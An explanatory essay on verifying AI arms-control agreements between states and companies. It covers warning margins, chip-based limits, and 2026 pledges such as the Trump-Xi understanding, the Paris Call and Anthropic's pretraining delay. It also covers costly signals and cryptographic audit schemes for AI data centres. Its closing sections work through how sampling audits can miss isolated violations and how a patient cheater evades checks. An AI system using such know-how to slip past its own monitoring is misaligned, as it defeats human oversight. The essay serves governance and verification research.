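# Verifying AI agreements: checks after the fact and assurance in advance

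## What arms-control verification does, and when it does it

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments developed the practice during the Cold War, mostly for nuclear weapons, using satellites, data exchanges and eventually inspectors at each other's bases. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three purposes: to catch violations, to discourage them, and to let countries that comply show that they do.

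Researchers are now working out how to apply the same practice to agreements that restrict artificial intelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the example of Plan A, a proposal from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race toward superintelligence. They would halt development of the most advanced systems in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the halt, each side would declare its computing hardware, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. A government considering such a deal would want to know whether the other side had complied so far and, though this is much harder to find out, whether it would still be complying next month.

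### Who checks whom

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "prover" for the side that has to show it complies and "verifier" for the side that checks. In a treaty between rivals, each country is usually both.

Arms-control verification uses both unilateral and cooperative means. Unilateral means, such as satellites, radar, intercepted signals and intelligence work, need no help from the country being monitored. Cooperative means require its help and include declarations of what it owns and where, inspections on its territory, and cameras or sensors that it allows others to install. Verifiers often combine the two. According to UNIDIR, the START I treaty let the United States and Russia ask each other to open the roofs of their missile silos for a set time so that satellites could count the missiles inside.

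Harack and colleagues expect unilateral means, such as satellites and spies, to show the broad outline of a rival's AI effort, including its spending on chips and power supply, and to help expose sites missing from its declarations. They do not expect these means to show reliably and continuously what the rival's computers are calculating. That requires the rival's cooperation, and a state that runs military or intelligence work on the same machines has good reasons to refuse.

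### Not firing a gun, and not having one

Suppose a man owns a gun, promises his neighbour not to fire it, and lets her count his cartridges every evening. If none is missing, she knows he has kept his promise so far, but she can't tell from the count whether he will keep it the next morning, because firing the gun takes only a second.

Now suppose he promises to own no gun, in a place where nobody sells them and making one takes a year. She visits once a month and looks for tools, steel tube or a half-finished barrel. If she finds nothing, she knows that he has no gun today and will not have one for about a year. If he starts work the day after her visit, she will find it a month later, with eleven months left to act. This inspection is laxer, but she learns far more about the future from it because breaking this promise takes a year.

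The promise not to fire is a conduct pledge, a promise to do or not do something with means one already has. Promises to keep humans in charge of military strikes, or not to train a certain kind of AI system on computers one already owns, are also conduct pledges. The promise to own no gun is a capability limit, a cap on the means themselves, such as ships, missile launchers, chips or data centres. Counting the cartridges gives retrospective verification, which is evidence that a party complied up to the moment of the check. Searching for a half-finished barrel can also give advance assurance, which is evidence today that a party cannot profit from a breach before others notice and respond.

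Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about beliefs and intentions from their study because they hold that no one can verify a declared intention. Evidence about what a party will do next month therefore has to come from what it will be able to do by then.

Much of the technical work on AI verification aims at proof after the fact. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a scheme in which a prover runs its computations in private and later demonstrates, inside a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, that they followed the rules. Even a good proof covers only computations that have already happened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices inside military AI systems that would report on whether the systems follow agreed rules. If the devices only report, their owner can stop the reporting and break the commitment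 at any moment. The paper adds that the arrangement might still hold where both sides want it to and either can respond in kind to a breach. Devices that blocked forbidden behaviour would come closer to a guarantee about the future.

### The warning margin

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has long called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of catching any militarily important violation while it could still counter the threat. That standard depends on three separate lengths of time.

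Build time runs from the first detectable step of a breach to a usable forbidden capability. Detection time runs from that same first step until the other side is confident that a breach is under way. Response time is how long the other side then needs to act effectively. What remains is the warning margin:

warning margin = build time − detection time − response time

Advance assurance exists when the margin is positive, meaning that build time exceeds detection time plus response time. If the margin is negative, a party can attempt a breakout, in which it leaves or breaks the agreement and rushes to build the forbidden capability, and expect to finish before the other parties can stop it.

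Gan derives a version of this condition for a pause between a leading AI power and a follower. If the follower secretly carries on, the delay before the leader finds out plus the delay before it restarts must be less than the time the follower needs to catch up. If the pause is due to end before the leader would have responded, the months left in the pause replace the sum of the two delays.

In a hypothetical case, states A and B agree to build no more large data centres, but B secretly starts one that will take twelve months to finish. Satellites detect the groundwork in the second month. A asks questions, gets evasive answers, and is confident by the end of the fourth month that B is cheating. A then needs five months to finish a half-built site of its own, which would cancel B's advantage. The margin is 12 − 4 − 5, or three months. B can work this out beforehand, so it has little reason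 to begin.

Now suppose the same two states promise only not to carry out a very large training run in the data centres they already have. B starts such a run the day after an audit. The run takes three months, and auditors find it in the records at the next audit, four months after the last. A again needs five months to respond, so the margin is 3 − 4 − 5, or minus six months. Although the audit detected the violation, A could not respond in time. Better auditing would not have fixed this, because even detection on the first day would leave a margin of 3 − 0 − 5, or minus two months.

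A capability limit gives advance assurance only if the capability is slow to build. Twelve months is a realistic build time for a very large site, but it is not a safe assumption. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, gives twelve months as the fastest planned build for a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, and around four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre so far. If the build in the first case takes four months instead of twelve and nothing else changes, the margin drops from plus three months to minus five.

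The margin can also shrink even if both countries comply. In Gan's illustrative model, the follower needs twelve months to catch up when the pause begins. After a year of full compliance, it needs only 8.6 months, because both countries keep adding computing power in the meantime. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

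All three times are less clear-cut than the arithmetic suggests. Build time is counted from the first *detectable* step, so a party that can plan and design unseen has done part of the work before the count begins. Detection time ends when there is confidence that a violation has occurred, which usually comes after the first suspicion. The Congressional Research Service describes the final judgement on compliance as more political than technical, because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt. An inspection to settle that doubt also takes time because, as UNIDIR points out, inspectors need approval, have to travel, and may meet a host who stalls.

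How quickly a state responds to a violation depends on its will as well as its means. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts during the Cold War thought their government would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them. If they were right, no build time would have been long enough for the United States to respond.

### Why chips are the part one can count

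An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers by passing enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them. Inference is running the trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as generating outputs from a given input using what the model learned in training.

Both need compute. Compute can mean the specialised chips that train and run AI, or the amount of arithmetic they perform, which engineers count in floating point operations (FLOP). FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats FLOP as a stock and FLOPS as a flow. A machine rated at one petaFLOPS performs a quadrillion operations every second, so over the 86,400 seconds in a day it performs 86,400 petaFLOP.

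A treaty can set a training threshold, which is a total number of operations above which a training run is banned or must be declared or monitored. It can also cap the number of chips a party owns, which limits how fast that party can reach a forbidden total. Chips that together sustain 10¹⁹ operations a second need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and half as many chips need twice as long. A low enough cap therefore lengthens build time even for a party that cheats with the chips it may legally own.

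Besides compute, AI development needs data and algorithms, which are both easy to copy. An inspector who finds no training code in a building has learned very little, because copies may be elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why chips are different. Large-scale training needs many of them, usually gathered in big data centres, where outsiders can notice them. Officials can measure what the chips can do and restrict who gets them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

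Counting chips gives AI something a little like the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors rely on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. The paper argues that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. A chip count does not provide one because, as Gan notes, the same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or support safety research. The count shows what the owner could do with the chips, but not what the owner is doing with them.

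Even as a measure of means, the chip count is incomplete. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. They also allow for rapid improvement in algorithms, which would let a party do more with the same hardware.

### A matter of degree

Retrospective verification and advance assurance are the two ends of a scale, and many arrangements would fall between them. For example, a state might keep its chips but store them under seal, away from any data centre, so that reinstalling them would take six weeks. If a broken seal raised the alarm within a day and the other side needed four weeks to respond, the margin would be thirteen days, which is some assurance but not much. Nuclear materials also differ in how long they take to turn into bomb components. The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites,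 estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The Congressional Research Service states that no treaty is fully verifiable. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told those deciding on the intermediate-range missile treaty that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", though he thought that treaty's layers of checks would be sufficient.

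In practice, whether a breach is detected in time is a matter of probability. In the invented data-centre case, A needs five of the twelve months to respond, so it must confirm the breach by the end of the seventh. If A's surveillance has a 30 percent chance of exposing the site in any given month, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 percent. That may be enough to deter B, since UNIDIR holds that even weak verification can discourage cheating by leaving a potential violator unsure of escaping detection. Whether it is enough for A depends on how much harm an undetected site could do.

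## Why a pledge about conduct can usually be confirmed only afterwards

In the data-centre example, state A had months to find B's hidden site because B had to build it first. A party can usually break a conduct pledge without building anything, which leaves the other party no similar period in which to detect preparations.

Suppose a government promises that a human officer will approve every strike by its armed drones. The drones keep the same sensors, warheads and computers, so the government can still break the promise. It can decide to do so at any moment, perhaps on the first night of a war, when waiting for an officer is most damaging. Until it acts on that decision, there is only an intention, which no inspector can examine. A record showing that an officer approved every past strike can confirm only that the government has kept its promise so far.

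If technicians can remove the approval step in a minute and the rival needs two weeks to adapt its defences, the warning margin is about minus two weeks, even if the rival learns of the change immediately.

Violations of some conduct pledges can be detected before they are complete because the forbidden act takes time. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and a verifier with live access to the computers could object during the run. That helps only if the verifier's side can respond before the run ends, which A could not do in the earlier example.

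### What a clean record is worth

A clean record is still some evidence that a state is trustworthy. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be trustworthy or careless, and that a careless state has a 10 percent chance of breaking its pledge in any given month. A careless state would then have only about an 8 percent chance of going two years without a breach (0.9²⁴). After two clean years, the rival should put the chance that the state is trustworthy at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.08), or about 93 percent.

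Now suppose the alternative to a trustworthy state is a patient one that plans to break the pledge once, in the week when it would gain the most. Until then it behaves as a trustworthy state would. Two years of clean inspections are equally likely from either state, so the rival's estimate that the state is trustworthy stays at 50 percent, however good the inspections are. Checks on past conduct can expose a careless state, but a patient one is usually the greater danger to a rival.

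Restraint can also end without anyone planning it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recount how Germany and Britain entered the Second World War bombing only each other's military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Neither government could have predicted this from the other's conduct in July.

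### One setting in the software

The same drone can wait for approval before firing or fire without it, depending on a software setting. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the two kinds of weapon may look alike from outside, and that a state could update its software after inspectors leave.

Inspectors could spend a week at a base, read the code and find the approval setting switched on in all 400 drones. The day after they leave, the owner could send out one update that lets all 400 fire without approval. By contrast, a state that wanted 400 extra missiles would need a factory, materials and a lot of time, and satellites might detect some of the work.

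One remedy would be to fit the weapons with devices that alert inspectors to any change in the software. Lamberth and Scharre think this would require further technical advances and states willing to accept continuous monitoring. They also warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off the alarm and make other states assume a breach. Even a perfect alarm would only shorten detection time, and the owner could still make the change in seconds.

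Fixing the rule in hardware, such as in memory the owner cannot rewrite, would lengthen build time, because the owner would have to replace parts across the whole fleet to get around it. The agreement would then restrict means as well as conduct.

States could also write rules about behaviour that others can see, such as how unmanned warships act near other vessels. Each side could check compliance by watching the other's ships, without reading any code. But the owner could still change the behaviour with an update, and some of the most dangerous uses are out of sight. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of AI in nuclear command and control, where a rival probably could not tell whether a state was respecting the limits.

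### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

Nuclear-armed states have faced this problem for decades. China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, though many in the West doubted it, and Russia dropped it in 1993. An inspector can check very little in such cases, because the missiles a country keeps for retaliation can also be used to strike first.

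A 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia is even more like the drone's approval setting. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other. Neither side could check the other's targeting computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

China's pledge was somewhat more credible because of how China stored its weapons. For decades, outside analysts believed that it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Joining them takes time, and a rival might notice. Any advance assurance came from this storage practice, which limited how many weapons were ready to launch, and it could last only as long as the practice did.

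In one respect, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is easier to check than a pledge about AI. A first nuclear strike would be unmistakable, so everyone would know afterwards that a state had broken its pledge. But a country attacked by drones can't see whether a person approved the attack. Even afterwards, a verifier would need records from the attacker's military to confirm that it had kept a pledge of human control.

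### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence contains no promise about who would strike first. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also reached an understanding about AI that day. The public knows of it mainly through the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

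Bessent described the agreement to CNBC the next day, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These rules differ, because a general who approved a campaign and then let software choose the targets would satisfy the second but perhaps not the first.

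VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people.

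The two governments have not agreed on a text against which to check conduct, and neither has announced a means of checking. If they wrote the rule down and kept tamper-proof logs of who approved each strike, a joint commission could read the logs after an operation, though probably not until well after, since a military is unlikely to open its command records to a rival during a war. Until then, each side could rely only on its spies. Their 2024 statement agreeing to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons has the same weakness.

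The same two militaries already review each other's conduct in encounters at sea and in the air, which both can observe. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their officers met in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen meeting and reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for these encounters during the year. Crews from both countries are present at each encounter, and each side can bring its own recordings to the review. This modest form of retrospective verification can settle arguments about past encounters, but a pilot can still fly too close in a later one.

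### The dialogue and the incident channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Shortly before the November meeting, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking how the text would define an incident and who would staff each end of the channel.

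Both governments can check whether the meetings take place. The next round was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They can also test whether somebody answers the line. They will find it much harder to check whether the other side reports what it should. If China hears nothing from Washington for six months, there may have been no incident, or the Americans may have kept one quiet. China could learn of an unreported incident only from another source, and would then have to show that it was serious enough to report.

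An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they have no verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and to prevent accidental escalation. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

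War on the Rocks does identify one way these measures could help with future conduct. Once two rivals have an established pattern of behaviour, a departure from it can be an early warning. If Chinese officials answered every query within a day for two years and then stopped, the Americans would have reason to look more closely. But a patient violator would keep answering until the day it broke the agreement, so this works only against a party that lets its preparations show.

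### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety led by France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch version published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word.

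Some of the commitments are easy to check. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and anyone can see whether they have, although the declaration sets no deadline. Developers also commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. An outside evaluator could test such a mechanism as soon as a company gave them access, but developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

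The test would show that the switch works, but no evaluator can test beforehand whether the company would use it on a profitable model that had begun to misbehave, because the company would make that decision only at the time. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents. If a company hid one, a government would find out only later, from a victim or an employee. The declaration includes confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could shorten the delay.

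The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that their authorities set or recognise, so regulators could do more where national law gives them the power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau finds nothing wrong with the statement itself but says it will never work unless regulators follow it up. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted, so most of the parties whose future conduct worries others had made no such pledge.

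### Anthropic's six weeks

Companies make conduct pledges too. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

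To confirm this, an outsider would need to know that Anthropic had planned to start in November and that it did not start before January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. From outside, a data centre busy with those later stages would look much the same.

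Some evidence for the delay predates the essay. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably rescheduled something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

The people best placed to check are the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to let work inside the company. With access to records of what its computers were doing, they could confirm in mid-December that no such run had begun, but not that none would begin the following week. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

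Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Checking that rule would require a log of every job that used the new model and a judgement about which jobs were safety work. According to Tech Trenches, the essay mentions that an evaluator could make that judgement but does not say that anyone will check the 14-day wait. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* observes, so Anthropic could drop one without breaking a promise.

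### Paying to be believed

A promise that nobody can check in advance may still be believable if breaking it would seriously harm the party that made it, or if making it required a sacrifice that a dishonest party would refuse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study this possibility in a hard case, where the United States gets far ahead in AI and its rivals fear a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be possible. But a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to promise now that it would not use such power to destroy other states.

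They use the term "costly signals" for actions that make a promise more believable in this way, and distinguish four kinds by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow that would damage its reputation if broken |
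| Sunk cost | Now | No | The money spent on mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

The second column matters less than the third, as a little algebra shows. Let S be everything the state loses regardless of its conduct, C what it loses only by breaking its word, and G what it gains by breaking it. The state ends up with −S if it keeps its word and G − S − C if it breaks it. Because S is the same in both cases, sunk and installment costs don't affect the choice of a state that cares only about these sums. Such a state breaks its word whenever G is larger than C.

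A state's sacrifices might still reveal its intentions, if only an honest state would make them. Patell and Guest argue that here an aggressive state would sacrifice more than a restrained one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to any state, and that an aggressive state expects to gain another 60 by crushing its rivals later. The restrained state would give up as much as 100 to be believed, but the aggressive one would give up as much as 160, so it will match any sacrifice the restrained state is willing to make. It then behaves well until it is strong enough to break its word.

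This leaves losses that depend on later conduct. In the example, a loss of 80 for breaking the promise would keep the aggressive state honest, since it would gain only 60. But by the time the promise matters, the state may be far more powerful, and the gain may have grown to 6,000. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. It particularly weakens reputation as a deterrent, because other states may no longer be able to punish a country that dominates them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

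The type-shift problem would remain even if the promise were sincere. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's preferences stay fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them. A rival might believe that today's leaders are restrained and still expect their successors, or the same leaders with overwhelming power, to behave differently. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps a little because it keeps supplying new evidence, though they class private assurances as cheap talk, since a state gives up nothing by making them.

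Domestic law could discourage leaders from breaking a promise. If a president had to consult Congress before using force, Congress would have a chance to object, and ignoring it would be politically damaging. Such a law would need careful drafting. One American bill defined a significant armed conflict partly by whether combat involving members of the armed forces would last more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might last only a day and involve no soldiers, so it could fall outside that definition.

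Among the costly signals, Patell and Guest find reducible costs relatively promising because they put something material at risk. For example, the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it had little control over, while still using them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States would then have to attack its rival and recover the chips at the same time. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise, and Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible instead of expensive.

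The pledges of 2026 put very little at risk by this standard. An understanding that exists only in an interview leaves each leader free to dispute what he agreed to. Anthropic's delay looks like a bigger sacrifice, since Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company has already lost that time, so while the delay may be evidence of what it cares about now, it does nothing to stop Anthropic from hurrying in February. The legal risk attached to the investor filing constrains the company more, though it covers only what the company told investors.

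### When some reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest do not conclude that promises are useless. Their hardest case assumes rivals are sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy them. Real governments are likely to doubt all three. A promise then only has to bring their fear below the level at which they would go to war.

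Suppose a rival puts the three probabilities at 50, 40 and 50 percent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. Multiplied together, they give a 10 percent chance of destruction. If the rival would go to war at anything above 8 percent, a signal that lowers the last probability to 35 percent brings the total down to 7 percent and may prevent the war. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same signal would lower the total from 50 to 35 percent, which is still far above 8 percent.

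The promise may not have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to believe it for only those five years. This eases the type-shift problem, because there will be fewer changes of government in that time.

Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, gives a further reason to think modest promises could help in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. If so, a country waiting for the best time to break its promise might never reach a point where doing so would bring a decisive gain. Mazarr still thinks Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to remove the fear, and he wants them mainly as a baseline for further confidence-building. If progress were sudden,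 the power-shift problem would return in full, and a rival might not tolerate a 7 percent risk of ceasing to exist even if it could tolerate the same risk of losing some ground.

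## The case for relying on checks after the fact

Checks after the fact can deter a state from breaking an agreement, even though they only examine past conduct. A state might comply while it waits for the best moment to cheat, and a rival could not detect that plan from its clean record. But if the state expects others to catch it afterwards and make it lose more than it gained, it has no reason to cheat even at that moment. The rival may therefore not need to know whether the state has such a plan.

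### When cheating does not pay

Let G again be what a state gains by breaking its word, and C what it loses if others catch it and respond. If q is the chance that they catch it, a state that cares only about these sums will comply when

q × C > G

If G is 60 and C is 100, the chance of detection has to be above 60 percent. If the other parties can raise the penalty to 1,000, anything above 6 percent is enough, so heavy penalties can make up for weak detection.

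In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied cheaters that want to stay hidden. Cankaya argues that such cheaters are far easier to guard against than open attackers. A state that wants to keep an agreement alive while breaking it must escape detection every time, whereas an open attacker can fail and try again.

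### Why frequent checks help

The parties to an agreement choose many times whether to comply, and they can punish each other for earlier choices. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Harack and colleagues explain that players who would cheat each other in a single round may cooperate if they would lose the benefits of later rounds by cheating.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a month to a state and should last another 24 months, so that staying honest is worth 240. Cheating brings in 30 a month until an audit exposes it, after which the agreement ends and the state gets nothing more. If perfect audits take place once a year, a state that starts cheating just after one collects 12 × 30, or 360, which is more than it would get by staying honest. If they take place every six months, it collects only 180, which is less. Cheating and honesty are worth the same when audits are eight months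 apart.

Frequent audits can deter cheating even if each one is likely to miss it. A monthly audit that catches cheating one time in five lets it run for about five months on average, which is worth 150 to the state. That is enough to deter this state, while a perfect yearly audit is not. Harack and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that even fairly impatient players can sustain cooperation if they meet often enough, because punishment would come soon after cheating.

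The arithmetic also shows a weakness in agreements with a fixed end date, such as the halt in Plan A. When only two months remain, honesty is worth 20 and a single month of cheating is worth 30. The parties would need the prospect of a further agreement to maintain the incentive to be honest.

### A sealed record

With AI, it is hard to raise the chance of detection without exposing the secrets in a rival's data centre. Most current designs therefore use a cryptographic commitment to separate recording from reading. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment prevents the prover from changing its record later, but nobody else can read it yet.

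The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can make a second file with the same hash or recover a file from its hash.

Cankaya describes how this could work in a data centre where a finished model answers requests:

1. A request arrives over a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, which is a device that copies passing traffic, calculates hashes of everything that goes in or out.
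2. The tap sends the verifier the hashes and nothing else. A glass splitter in the cable gives the prover a copy, so the prover can confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets.
3. The prover keeps the traffic itself, along with a log of what each stretch of it was.
4. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a sealed room of computers. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the prover fails the check.
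5. The computers in the room run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also test whether the rules allowed this use, and then release only a verdict.

The prover cannot substitute a harmless file in the fourth step, because its hash would not match. It also cannot easily pass off a banned model's output as an approved model's, because the approved model would give a different answer in the fifth step.

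Both sides have to trust the sealed room. Harack and colleagues would put it in a neutral data centre. Cankaya prefers a room inside the prover's own data centre, so that secret data never leave the building. This room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would do the same work, and no verdict would leave the room unless their results matched. Cankaya chose this arrangement because rivals can hardly ever prove to each other that nobody has tampered with a chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip just by altering its chemical make-up, without adding any circuits that an inspector could find.

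In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar check for training, in which AI chips would log values during a training run that the prover would later have to reproduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic test. Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on the declared data, and sees whether the first leads to the second.

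### Four moments

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in such a scheme: the prover applies the rule, commits to a record of what it did, has its claims checked, and faces enforcement if it broke the rule. These moments can be far apart. Suppose a treaty bans training on data about dangerous viruses. A developer trains a model on 1 March and commits to a record the same day. The verifier tests a sample on 1 June and finds the banned data, and the other parties impose sanctions on 1 August.

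Verifiers generally want these gaps to be short because the developer can use the model in the meantime, as it has for five months in this case. Provers may want them to be long. A defence ministry might allow last year's records to be tested in a sealed room but not last night's, since old secrets do less harm if they leak. A commitment makes this compromise possible because the record stays fixed however long the parties wait. Harack and colleagues add that provers too may accept short gaps, since quick rounds of checking make cooperation more stable.

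Waiting can also help the verifier. Cankaya points out that auditors could recheck old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to fool tests that nobody has invented yet. That only works if the prover keeps the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. One of their suggestions for protecting users is to delete the data after a short period, perhaps days, which would prevent auditors from rechecking it with later software.

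Verifiers can also check past work before the prover benefits from it. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, equipment at the data centre would encrypt everything the centre produced, and the prover could not open its own newly trained model until the verifier released a key. Like chips that block forbidden work, this scheme depends on hardware that the prover cannot bypass.

### How many samples are enough

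Checking every record would cost far too much, so auditors would rely on random samples. If a prover commits n violations and the verifier checks each record with probability p, each violation escapes with probability 1 − p. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the verifier checks one record in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Number of violations | Chance of catching at least one |
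|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling at this rate will almost certainly expose a habit, but it will almost certainly miss an isolated act.

If the verifier instead makes a fixed number of checks, its chance of finding a false record depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a prover that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. That is true whether the prover has a million records or a billion.

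Cankaya considers a larger case, in which 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. The checks are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran as claimed without revealing anything else about it. These proofs might one day replace the sealed room. With a fairly small model, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failed check would give 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules.

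But 0.028 percent of 17 billion requests is still nearly five million. If a weapons team needed only a thousand answers from the model, the day's checks would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of including any of them.

Even a poor test can work if cheating is common enough. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a test that recognises only 1 percent of dishonest answers and a company that cheats on a tenth of its requests, perhaps by running a cheaper model than its customers paid for. It finds that about 3,000 checks would catch the company with 95 percent probability. If the company cheated on one request in 1,000, the same test would need about 300,000 checks.

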